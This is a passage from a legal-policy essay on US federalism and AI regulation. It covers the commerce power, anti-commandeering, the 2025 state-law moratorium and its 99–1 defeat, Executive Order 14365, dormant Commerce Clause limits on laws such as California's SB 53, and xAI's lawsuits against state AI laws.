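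Defenders of a federal maximum also tend to count the effects of one state's rules on other states, but not the harms that cross state lines when safeguards are weak. If a model helps someone shut down a power grid, the damage may fall on a state that had no say in the developer's safeguards. A federal minimum might give people in Ohio a model shaped by the New York legislature, while a maximum might expose people in New York to a danger that their own legislature would have reduced. In the search cases, the burden of the rule and the harm it prevents both stay mostly within the state. With frontier models, both cross state lines, which is a good reason for Congress to set some national rule, but it does not determine whether states should be able to add to it.

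### Which direction is safer?

It is usually clear which of two rules gives a person more constitutional protection. The New Jersey driver is better protected if the police must show that she knew she could refuse. That rule may also let a thief go free when a court excludes the evidence. Under the civil-liberties model, this harm to victims does not affect what federal law guarantees, because victims have no federal right to a conviction.

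Even within civil-rights law, it can be unclear whether a state law adds protection. In *Guerra*, the majority warned that a state could not require special treatment for pregnant workers based on stereotypes about their needs and abilities. Early in the twentieth century, states limited women's working hours in the name of protecting them, and those laws also kept women out of jobs. White's dissent reported the fear that preferential leave would revive the thinking behind them. The majority upheld California's leave law partly because it covered only the period when a woman was physically unable to work.

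The Justice Department (2026) raised a related objection in the Colorado case, arguing that two provisions of the state's 2024 law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. One required companies to prevent unintended disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule or tool disadvantages one group more than another. The other exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 percent of male applicants and 40 percent of female applicants. The company could close the gap by removing an irrelevant question, and nobody would have much reason to object. But if it added points to women's scores instead, some men might lose jobs because of their sex.

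The objection to the exemption seems stronger than the objection to the disparate-impact duty. Federal employment law has restricted practices with an unjustified disparate impact since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, so a court that accepted the department's broader theory would cast doubt on federal law too. But the dispute shows that a state can't assume its anti-discrimination rule gives everyone at least the federal minimum.

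Another problem with safety rules for models is that reducing one danger can increase another. Safety rules also differ from rights in who controls the protection. The New Jersey driver can consent to the search once she knows she may refuse, but no user of an AI model can consent to a catastrophic risk on behalf of the strangers it might hurt. Under the state frontier laws, the attorney general brings the case for civil penalties, not the injured person. These laws protect the public as a whole, so they are more like rules on dam construction than a right to a lawyer.

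Some state AI laws do create individual rights. Colorado's replacement law gives consumers rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If federal law guaranteed a rejected loan applicant only a notice that the lender had used AI, and a state added a right to an explanation, the applicant would clearly have more protection. The lender would bear a cost, but *Guerra* and the federal financial privacy law show that Congress can accept such costs.

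### The rules closest to the model and farthest from it

States are regulating AI at both ends of this range. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) lists their main concerns as how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers do to prevent a catastrophe. In March 2026, the Trump administration proposed preempting state rules on both safety and discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). The civil-liberties model supports keeping the discrimination rules much more strongly than it supports keeping any state rule on training.

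Congress has considered separating such subjects before. The Center for American Progress notes that the two main federal privacy bills of recent years would have displaced some state privacy laws and preserved others that protect consumers and civil rights. As a rule of thumb, Bullock considers the states' case strongest on local matters of health, safety and welfare, and the federal case strongest on interstate commerce and national security. Bullock thinks the federal government would ideally take the lead on frontier AI development, but opposes displacing state laws on subjects that a federal statute does not address. Even Frazier would let states police unfair and deceptive practices and set standards for the AI they buy.

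The table starts with the New Jersey search rule for comparison, then lists state AI rules from most to least similar to the civil-liberties model. Unlike in that model, the Constitution does not set the federal minimum for nearly all of these AI rules, so Congress may change the minimum or turn it into a maximum. Limits on a state's own agencies may be an exception, because Congress has less power over state governments than over companies.

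| State rule | Does it bind the state itself? | Do its effects stay in the state? | Is it clear which version protects people more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader right against car searches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on how state agencies use AI | Yes | Mostly, though a large state's purchasing rules can influence products | Usually |
| Privacy rules for companies | No | Mostly, unless a company adopts one policy nationwide | Usually, if the law defines "more protective" by subject |
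| Rules against discrimination by employers and lenders using AI | No | Mostly, since they govern decisions about residents | Often, but helping one applicant can disadvantage another |
| Incident reports, published safety plans and audits for frontier developers | No | Partly: the model need not change, but published information reaches everyone | Yes for an earlier report to officials, no for early publication of a flaw |
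| Rules on how developers train models | No | No, since customers everywhere get the same model | Often not, because reducing one risk can increase another |

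## What Congress may and may not order

A national AI law must rest on one of Congress's enumerated powers. Even then, the anti-commandeering rule bars Congress from ordering states to pass, refrain from passing or carry out legislation. Congress may offer states money in return for cooperation, but the Constitution limits the conditions it can attach.

### Which AI models Congress can regulate

A national AI law would rest mainly on Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states. Until 1937 the Supreme Court usually treated production as a local matter outside that power. On that view, Congress could have regulated sales of an AI model but not its training. The Court then dropped the distinction between production and commerce, and for decades accepted almost every use of the commerce power.

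The Supreme Court set a limit in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). A San Antonio high school senior had brought a handgun to school, and federal prosecutors charged him under a 1990 law against having a gun near a school. Five justices held that Congress had no power to pass the law. Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the people, goods and vehicles that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it. Carrying a gun near a school is not an economic activity, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the gun had any link to interstate commerce. The government argued that violence in schools damages education and therefore the economy. The majority thought this reasoning would give Congress the general police power that belongs to the states.

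The same five justices went further in the U.S. Supreme Court's *US v Morrison* (2000). A college student who said two football players had raped her sued them under a federal law for victims of gender-motivated violence. Congress had gathered extensive evidence of what such violence costs the economy, but the Court held that Congress may not regulate noneconomic violent crime on the basis of its combined effects across the country.

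Congress may regulate local economic activity based on its combined effect on interstate commerce. Angel Raich, a seriously ill Californian, used marijuana that two caregivers grew for her within the state at no charge, as California law permitted. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could ban it anyway. The Court relied on a 1942 decision about a farmer who grew wheat for use on his own farm. One farmer's wheat hardly matters, but many farmers growing their own can change the national price. Congress needed only a rational basis for thinking that homegrown marijuana, taken together, would undercut federal control of the national market.

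Chief Justice Roberts added another limit in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the case about the Affordable Care Act. He and the four dissenting justices concluded that the commerce power covers only people already engaged in commercial activity, so Congress could not use it to make people buy health insurance. The Court upheld the requirement only as a tax.

Under these cases, Congress can easily justify regulating a frontier developer that sells access to its model nationwide. The model reaches customers through the internet, a channel of interstate commerce, and training is how the company makes its product. *NFIB* would not excuse the developer from an audit or a reporting duty, since it is already in the business. A law requiring every American company to buy insurance against AI disasters would be harder to defend.

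A company might instead keep a model to itself and use it to write code or design the next model. Such a model resembles the farmer's wheat because it replaces software and labor the company would otherwise buy, and its work improves products that the company sells everywhere. The comparison is imperfect because wheat and marijuana are interchangeable goods that easily enter the market, while a model kept in a company's data center gets out only if someone steals or releases it. But Congress could rationally conclude that a safety law would fail if developers could avoid it by delaying a release.

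Publishing a model's weights for free does not take the model out of interstate commerce. People in every state can download the files, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to ban marijuana that Raich had received for free.

The hardest case is a university that trains a model for research, sells nothing and never releases it. The university could argue that research is no more commercial than going to school. The government could answer that *Raich* defined economic activity to include producing a commodity, and that nobody performs 10^26 computing operations without buying or renting chips. It could also cite Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Raich*, which concluded that the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress regulate even noneconomic local activity if leaving it out would undercut a larger regulation of the interstate market. A frontier law covering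 both universities and companies would therefore be safer than one aimed at university research alone.

Congress could strengthen its position by limiting the law to models trained on hardware that had crossed state lines, which would supply the link to interstate commerce missing in *Lopez*. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in *Raich*, wrote that the majority had reduced *Lopez* to "little more than a drafting guide", which is probably a fair description for laws regulating AI developers. The limits on the commerce power would matter more if Congress tried to punish ordinary assaults because the attacker had asked a chatbot for advice, since such a law would look much like the one in *Morrison*.

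### Why Congress cannot give orders to states

The commerce power lets Congress regulate people and companies, but not order state governments to carry out federal regulation. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make states choose between regulating low-level radioactive waste as Congress instructed and taking ownership of it. Five years later, in *Printz v. United States*, the Court struck down a federal requirement that local law enforcement officers run background checks on people buying handguns.

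Both cases involved orders to act. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to orders not to act. A 1992 federal law had barred states from authorizing sports betting, with exceptions for a few states such as Nevada, but had not made sports betting a federal crime. In 2014, New Jersey repealed its own ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks to help Atlantic City's struggling casinos. The sports leagues sued, arguing that the repeal amounted to authorization.

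Justice Alito, writing for the majority, agreed that the repeal broke the federal law, but held that the law was unconstitutional. The leagues had argued that Congress may forbid a state to pass a law even though it may not order the state to pass one. Alito called the distinction "empty" because telling one state to outlaw betting and telling another to keep its existing ban both put the legislature under federal control, "as if federal officers were installed in state legislative chambers". He gave three reasons for the rule against such orders: dividing power protects liberty, voters need to know which government to blame, and Congress should pay for its own programs instead of passing the cost to the states.

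The rule limits a federal minimum for AI as well as a maximum. Congress can require developers to report incidents within 15 days, and it can stop a state from excusing them. It cannot order Ohio to pass a frontier AI law, forbid New York to repeal its 72-hour deadline or make California's emergency officials process federal reports. To enforce a minimum, Congress would need federal officials or states that volunteered. It can let states choose between running a program that meets federal standards and leaving the job to the federal government, as it did in a surface mining law that the Court upheld in 1981. Congress may also bar states from regulating an activity unless they follow federal standards, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) explains.

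Congress may regulate states through rules that also apply to private parties. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld a federal law restricting the release of personal information from driver's license records because the law bound private companies that handled the data as well as the states that collected it. The Court used similar reasoning in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) to reject Texas's challenge to a law that requires "active efforts" to keep a Native American family together before a child goes into foster care. That duty applied to private parties as well as state agencies. A federal safety rule could therefore cover a frontier model at the University of California on the same terms as one at Stanford.

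### What makes a preemption clause valid

The anti-commandeering rule seems to threaten every preemption clause, since many of them are worded as orders to states. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, provides that no state may "enact or enforce" a law on airline prices. In *Murphy*, Alito explained that the wording does not decide the matter. A clause is a genuine preemption provision if it meets two conditions:

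1. It rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. The Supremacy Clause does not count, because it only settles which law prevails in a conflict.
2. The best reading of the clause is that it regulates private actors, not states.

Alito read the airline clause as giving airlines a federal right to set their own prices, subject only to federal limits. The betting law gave nobody a right to open a betting business, and the provision that New Jersey challenged did not forbid anyone to open one, so the provision could only be an order to state legislatures.

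Riggs's essay *Moratoria After Murphy* uses federal marijuana law as a contrast. A state cannot make marijuana legal for its residents, because Congress has made possession a federal crime. But the state does not have to keep its own ban or help enforce the federal one.

### Could Congress ban state AI laws and put nothing in their place?

The question is practical because Congress came close to enacting a bare moratorium. On May 22, 2025, the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other technology, and laws meant to clear legal obstacles to AI. It put no new duties on developers. Supporters wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote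 *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* to answer the public's questions about it. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, accepted that federal preemption could in principle give developers consistent rules and make compliance simpler.

The moratorium easily meets the first condition in *Murphy*. Farlow argues in *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"* that the commerce power clearly covers the AI market. The dispute is over whether the moratorium regulated private actors.

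Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* argues that it did not, because the text did not purport to regulate private conduct. On this view, the airline clause was valid because it was part of a comprehensive federal scheme for airlines, and AI had no such scheme. The moratorium would have given developers some freedom, but only as a by-product of restricting the states. If such a by-product counted as a federal right, Congress could turn almost any order to a state into preemption. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *Algorithmic Supremacy*, also emphasizes that *Murphy* treated orders forbidding states to act the same as orders requiring them to act.

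Riggs thinks a bare moratorium would be bad policy but constitutional. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because too little federal regulation came with it. Congress can also create rights without regulating anything. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without setting up a scheme for making them. Riggs likewise reads the moratorium as giving people a federal right not to be subject to certain kinds of state laws.

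Riggs also argues from the dormant Commerce Clause, which the Supreme Court used to strike down an Illinois rule about truck mudflaps. He reasons that if the Constitution alone can invalidate such laws, Congress must be able to do so by statute. This is sound but limited, because courts use the clause to strike down only laws that discriminate against other states or burden interstate commerce too heavily. The moratorium would also have blocked laws with few effects outside the state that passed them.

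A third argument is weaker. Riggs supposes that Congress passes a valid law that regulates companies and preempts state rules, then repeals the duties on companies and keeps the preemption clause. He thinks the repeal could not turn that clause into an order to the states. But someone who agrees with Just Security would say that the clause was valid only because of the duties, so the example assumes the point in dispute.

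Riggs has the better reading of *Murphy*. Alito described the airline act as lifting federal regulation and did not make the clause's validity depend on the remaining federal rules. The moratorium would also have protected businesses from state restrictions, whereas the betting law stopped New Jersey from giving businesses more freedom. The exception for state laws that clear obstacles to AI makes this reading easier to defend, since a ban on those laws would have resembled the betting law. Hung objects that the moratorium would have displaced state laws whether or not they conflicted with a federal one, but the same is true of the airline clause.

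No court has ruled on a moratorium like this one, so the question is still open. The nearest precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred states from taxing internet access. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* notes that some scholars doubt whether even that narrow ban would survive *Murphy*, and that the AI moratorium would have reached much further into the states' police powers. The breadth of a ban matters more to whether it is wise than to whether it is valid under *Murphy*, since the test depends on whom the law regulates. But judges who thought a clause displaced too much state law might be less willing to find that it gives private parties a right.

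A moratorium that blocked only new state laws would raise a further problem. Suppose California banned students from using AI to write essays before the moratorium began, and Montana tried to do the same once it was in force. Only California's ban would take effect, so it would be hard to identify anything that all students had a federal right to do. Riggs answers that the right is to be free of later state laws, and that preemption clauses often target types of law instead of types of conduct. He suggests that Congress remove any doubt by making people immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a certain date.

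### Adding federal duties

Congress could avoid most of this argument by combining the moratorium with rules for developers, as the bipartisan draft of June 2026 would do for state laws on model development. A federal statute that required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and freed them from any other duties on those subjects, would plainly regulate private companies. Alito explained *Arizona v. United States* in the same way, saying that federal law imposed registration duties on noncitizens and also gave them a right to be free from any others.

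Federal duties on companies would not make a preemption clause constitutional if the clause was really an order to states. The betting law also restricted private people who ran betting schemes under state law, and the Court still struck down its ban on state authorization. The duties would, however, make it easier to read the clause as protecting the companies subject to them.

That protection would be clearest where the federal duties and the preemption covered the same subject. If Congress required developers to report stolen model weights and barred all state AI laws, the statute would be a bare moratorium on subjects such as AI therapy chatbots, where it imposed no federal duties. The ban would still be valid on Riggs's reading, while Just Security's argument would apply to the part that went beyond the federal duties. In Bullock's example, Congress would require developers to publish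 safety information and protect whistleblowers, and would preempt only state laws on those two subjects. That law would be valid under either reading.

### Rules for a state's own agencies

A federal ban on states regulating their own use of AI would be much harder to defend. Suppose a governor forbids state agencies to deny welfare benefits solely on an algorithm's recommendation, and Congress declares such rules unenforceable. The governor's rule binds state employees, not a private company, so Congress would be telling a state how to run its own offices. That is close to what the Supreme Court struck down in *Printz*.

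Read literally, the House moratorium could have applied to such rules, since it covered "any law or regulation" regulating AI systems and did not exempt laws that governed only the state itself. A court would probably have read it more narrowly or declined to apply it to these rules. The case would be harder to decide if the state rule also set requirements for companies selling AI to its agencies. A vendor could claim a federal right to be free from special state rules on its product, and the state could answer that any customer may decide what to buy.

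Congress could still regulate state agencies through rules that covered everyone. If it required all employers to tell job applicants when they used AI to screen them, the rule would bind a state highway department as well as a private construction company, and a state could not exempt its own agencies.

### Paying states to stop

Congress can also use conditions on federal money to get states to do what it cannot order them to do. In 1984 it directed the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5 percent of certain highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the condition 7–2. It held that a condition on federal money must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, relate to the purpose of the funding and not require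 states to violate the Constitution. The condition must also not be so coercive that states have no real choice, and South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

The coercion limit had little practical effect until *NFIB* in 2012. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion could lose all its existing Medicaid money, which was more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. Seven justices found the condition unconstitutional, and Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". After the ruling, states could refuse the expansion and keep the money they already received.

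The Senate turned to this power in June 2025, largely for procedural reasons. Republicans were using reconciliation, a process that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Senate rules exclude provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget, and a ban on state AI laws does not obviously spend or save money. Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the responsible committee, therefore linked the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion fund for building internet networks. The bill would add $500 million to the program.

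According to the Center for American Progress, one draft would have bound states whether or not they took any of the new money. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more closely to the broadband funds. The center argued that the revised text still put the whole $42.5 billion at risk, not just the new $500 million.

The difference between those two sums would have been central to a lawsuit. The offer would look like the one in *Dole* if a state could refuse a share of the extra $500 million and lose nothing else, but more like *NFIB* if refusing also endangered money that states had already planned to spend. A commentary in The Daily Signal raised the second concern. It compared federal grants to contracts between governments and doubted that states could consent freely if the Commerce Department could take back funds and release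 them only on new terms.

The condition was also only weakly related to the funding. In *Dole*, the Court accepted that a drinking age served the same goal as highway money, safe travel between states. Broadband networks carry AI services, but a ban on discrimination by hiring software has no effect on laying cable. Still, courts have rarely struck down conditions for this reason. Estrada (2025) points out in *Artificial Authority* that the federal government usually uses grants to encourage higher standards, whereas the Trump administration's 2025 plan to steer money away from states with strict AI laws would use them to discourage regulation. The December 2025 executive order renewed that threat, according to the Harvard Law Review, but a president has less control over grants than Congress does.

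The amounts of money involved support Congress on the question of coercion. California's share of the broadband program was about $1.9 billion, paid once, which is less than 1 percent of the state's annual spending. Medicaid money arrives every year and pays for the medical care of millions of people. But paying states is a poor way to create a national rule. California could afford to refuse, and its laws would still bind the developers that the moratorium was supposed to protect. The pressure would have been strongest on poorer rural states, which had received more broadband money per resident and had fewer AI laws to give up. The Daily Signal concluded that the moratorium would fail to free AI companies from the large progressive states.

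### The vote of 99 to 1

Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called it "constitutional kryptonite", but the reason he gave was that states should be able to try different approaches, according to National Law Review's *Necessary Standard or Federal Overreach*. Most state attorneys general also objected. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* criticized the lack of federal safeguards to replace the state laws.

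Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn that cut the moratorium from ten years to five. Blackburn is a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She soon turned against the compromise, saying that it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium from the bill. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 on July 1, 2025, and President Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later.

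Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. The compromise had collapsed by the time they voted, and Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. In November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add a preemption provision to the annual defense bill, but that also failed. Bullock expected any later moratorium to need substantive federal AI rules alongside it. Outside reconciliation, a moratorium would need 60 Senate votes, including some from senators who wanted such rules.

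## State AI laws while no federal statute overrides them

A company can challenge a state AI law in court even if Congress has not acted to override it. The company must show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute passed for another purpose. Both arguments worked in August 2025, when a federal judge in Sacramento struck down two California laws on deceptive AI-generated election content. One required large online platforms to block or label such content. The judge found that this conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The other restricted people from distributing the content, which he held violated the First Amendment.

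The state frontier laws are harder to attack on this ground because they govern what developers plan, publish and report, not what users say. Their opponents mainly argue that the laws burden interstate commerce or force companies to speak.

### Discrimination and excessive burden

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce but does not specify how far states may burden that commerce when Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court has inferred a limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress can lift this limit, though it cannot lift the Constitution's limits on state restrictions of speech. In 1945 Congress allowed states to keep taxing and regulating insurance, and a year later the Court upheld a South Carolina tax that applied only to out-of-state insurers. A federal AI law that clearly authorized stricter state rules could therefore remove the Commerce Clause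 objection to them.

Courts are toughest on laws that favor local interests. New Jersey banned most out-of-state garbage to save landfill space, and the Court struck down the ban in *City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978) because Philadelphia's garbage was no more harmful than New Jersey's own. A state that audited only out-of-state developers would almost certainly lose too. The state frontier laws treat all large developers alike. The New York and Illinois laws fall mainly on outsiders because most of those developers are in California, but that does not make the laws discriminatory. Also in 1978, the Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil refiners from running gas stations, although every refiner it affected came from another state.

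Laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike face a looser test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know the high-quality fruit came from there. The company packed them 31 miles away in Blythe, California, and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant to comply. The Court held that an even-handed law is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits", and that Arizona's interest in promoting its growers did not justify the expense.

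### What *Pork Producers* left

California's pork law was even-handed in this sense, but its costs fell almost entirely on other states, because Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and raise very little of it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the producers argued that the Constitution almost always forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control business in other states.

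All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch explained that in the older cases the producers cited, on milk, liquor and beer prices, the Court had condemned states for protecting their own businesses or consumers at the expense of other states. A ban on all laws that change what people do in other states would endanger many ordinary taxes and environmental laws. But his opinion left room for some limit on whom a state may regulate. In a footnote, he described a law the Court had struck down in 1982 as one that directly regulated transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it.

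The justices disagreed about *Pike*. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh the cost of pork against the suffering of pigs. Sotomayor and Kagan thought judges could weigh the two, but that the producers had not alleged a heavy enough burden. The four dissenters would have let the claim proceed. The producers lost 5–4, even though six justices accepted that courts could weigh a law's burdens against its benefits and five, including Barrett, thought the alleged burden was substantial.

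Two appeals courts applied the decision in 2025. Minnesota had barred excessive price increases on generic drugs sold in the state, even when the manufacturer had sold them to a wholesaler elsewhere. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, kept the law on hold because it set prices for transactions entirely outside the state. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld that state's limits on card club owners investing in casinos in other states. The difference seems to be whether the people bound by the law have chosen to do the regulated business in the state, as California's licensed club owners had.

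### Could the Commerce Clause defeat SB 53?

A company challenging California's SB 53 would do best to attack its reach beyond California. The pork law covered only meat sold in the state, but SB 53 covers anyone who trains a frontier model, even if the developer neither sells nor operates there. Read literally, it would make a company in Texas that used a model only in its Texas laboratories send California regular summaries of the risks. That looks like the category of law Gorsuch set aside in his footnote. The company could also bring a *Pike* claim, arguing that if fifty states each required their own reports on their own deadlines, the total burden would far exceed what any one state gained.

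California would answer that SB 53 sets no prices and requires no change to any model, so a developer can obey it without changing any transaction outside the state. The burden consists mostly of documents that the largest developers were already writing. The benefit is a lower risk of mass casualties, and judges are much less willing to second-guess a safety law than one that promotes a state's melon growers. The law's literal reach would also matter little in practice, because nearly every company large enough to train a frontier model has offices or customers in California, and a state generally cannot sue a company that has no connection with it. A court troubled by the Texas example could decline to apply the law to that company and leave it in force for everyone else.

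California has the stronger side of this argument against any developer it is likely to sue. A rule about training would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, but after *Pork Producers* its effect on customers in other states would not be enough for a court to strike it down.

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* makes a broader case for the states. In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York law on sexual material online because websites could not tell which visitors were in New York and would have had to change their content nationwide. Websites can now locate and verify their users, a change the Supreme Court relied on in 2025 when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The essay concludes that companies can also adapt their AI services state by state, so different state laws no longer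 add up to an unconstitutional burden.

The Texas case was about free speech, not commerce, but its practical point holds for chatbots and hiring tools. The point is a weaker defense of the frontier laws, because a developer can't limit a published safety plan to readers in California. The essay also claims that state AI laws do not try to regulate conduct wholly outside the state, which reads the text of SB 53 too generously.

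### Executive Order 14365

President Trump made the Commerce Clause central to his case against state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate removed the moratorium from its budget bill, he signed Executive Order 14365. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and assigns several agencies roles in removing state laws that obstruct it.

The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws in court, as violations of the Commerce Clause, as preempted by existing federal rules, or on any other legal ground. The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including those that make AI models change their "truthful outputs" and those that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Seven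 weeks after the deadline, Jenner & Block found that the department had still not published the list.

The delay matters because other parts of the order depend on the list. As far as federal law allowed, a state with a listed law was to lose its share of the broadband money left over after paying for new networks. Within 90 days of the list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Trump also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a separate deadline to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

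The administration has continued to press states on this last subject. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

### Why an order cannot preempt

The Supremacy Clause does not place executive orders above state law. An executive order can tell federal officials how to use powers that Congress has given them, but it cannot make the president's policy binding on the states. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the order does not identify a federal statute that state AI laws violate. The task force can argue that a state law is unconstitutional, but so can any affected company, and the law stays in force unless a judge agrees.

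The agencies have the same problem. Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, but no statute tells it to regulate AI safety reports. In the closest precedent, a federal appeals court in 2019 threw out the FCC's attempt to bar states from passing net neutrality rules, which forbid internet providers to block or slow down websites. The court held that because the FCC had decided it lacked the power to impose such rules itself, it could not forbid states to do so.

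The FTC has authority over deception, but a policy statement only gives the agency's opinion. The theory behind it is also weak for most state laws. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants partly by how far they live from the office, and a state requires the employer to drop that factor because it screens out a racial group without predicting performance. The new ranking would not deceive anyone. The theory would be stronger against a law that required a chatbot to give users false information, but the FTC Act already forbids companies to mislead customers, so a court could find a conflict without a policy statement.

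The essay notes that only Congress can authorize new conditions on federal grants, including the broadband money, and those conditions must also satisfy the spending-power test. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal testing of top AI models before release, but that testing doesn't displace any state law either.

An order with no legal force can still discourage states from regulating AI, because defending a law in court is expensive and states don't want to lose grants. But states have continued to regulate it. Illinois enacted its frontier law almost seven months after the order, and on October 1 Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

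### The Justice Department in Colorado and Minnesota

In April 2026, the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the administration's first attempt under the order to have a court invalidate a state AI law. The department argued only that the law violates equal protection and did not join xAI's claim that it burdens interstate commerce. Jenner & Block notes that the government's complaint does not mention the law's effect on other states. The omission is surprising because the administration had blamed state AI laws for dividing the national market. It may mean that government lawyers thought the Commerce Clause claim was weaker after *Pork Producers*.

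No judge has ruled on these claims. Three days after the department stepped in, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in the case. It gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction once Colorado had finished the rules for the 2024 law or any replacement. According to Baker McKenzie, the order also stopped Colorado from opening investigations into alleged violations during the pause.

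Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) calls it a narrower framework for automated decisions. The state attorney general scheduled a hearing on the rules for October 26, and Mills reported earlier that month that xAI's suit was still pending and enforcement still suspended. If xAI continues, it will have to rewrite its complaint, since the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

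Colorado's leaders already wanted to retreat from the state's 2024 AI law, and xAI's lawsuit probably hastened the change. Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had both criticized the law long before xAI sued, and legislators had already postponed it.

The Justice Department was more cautious in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. Constantin reported that the department took no side in its filing on whether the judge should block the law. The department argued that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the industry. Neither point invalidates a state law that Congress has not preempted.

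The ban also had unusually broad support, with 197 legislators voting for it and one against, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). AI Challenge Watch notes that the judge refused an injunction without deciding whether xAI's free-speech claim was likely to succeed. The law's current status is uncertain, because *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported on October 6 that the company had blocked it.

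### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI's California suit matters more for the frontier laws, because it asks whether a state may make AI developers publish information at all. California's AB 2013 has required developers since January 1, 2026, to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems offered to Californians. The law lists twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and when the developer collected it. Unlike SB 53, it has no size threshold, and it covers systems released since 2022.

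The company sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that California's law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets without payment and was too vague to follow.

When a law compels a company to speak, the outcome of a First Amendment challenge depends largely on which of three tests the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains them as follows.

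| Test | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer*, for some required commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

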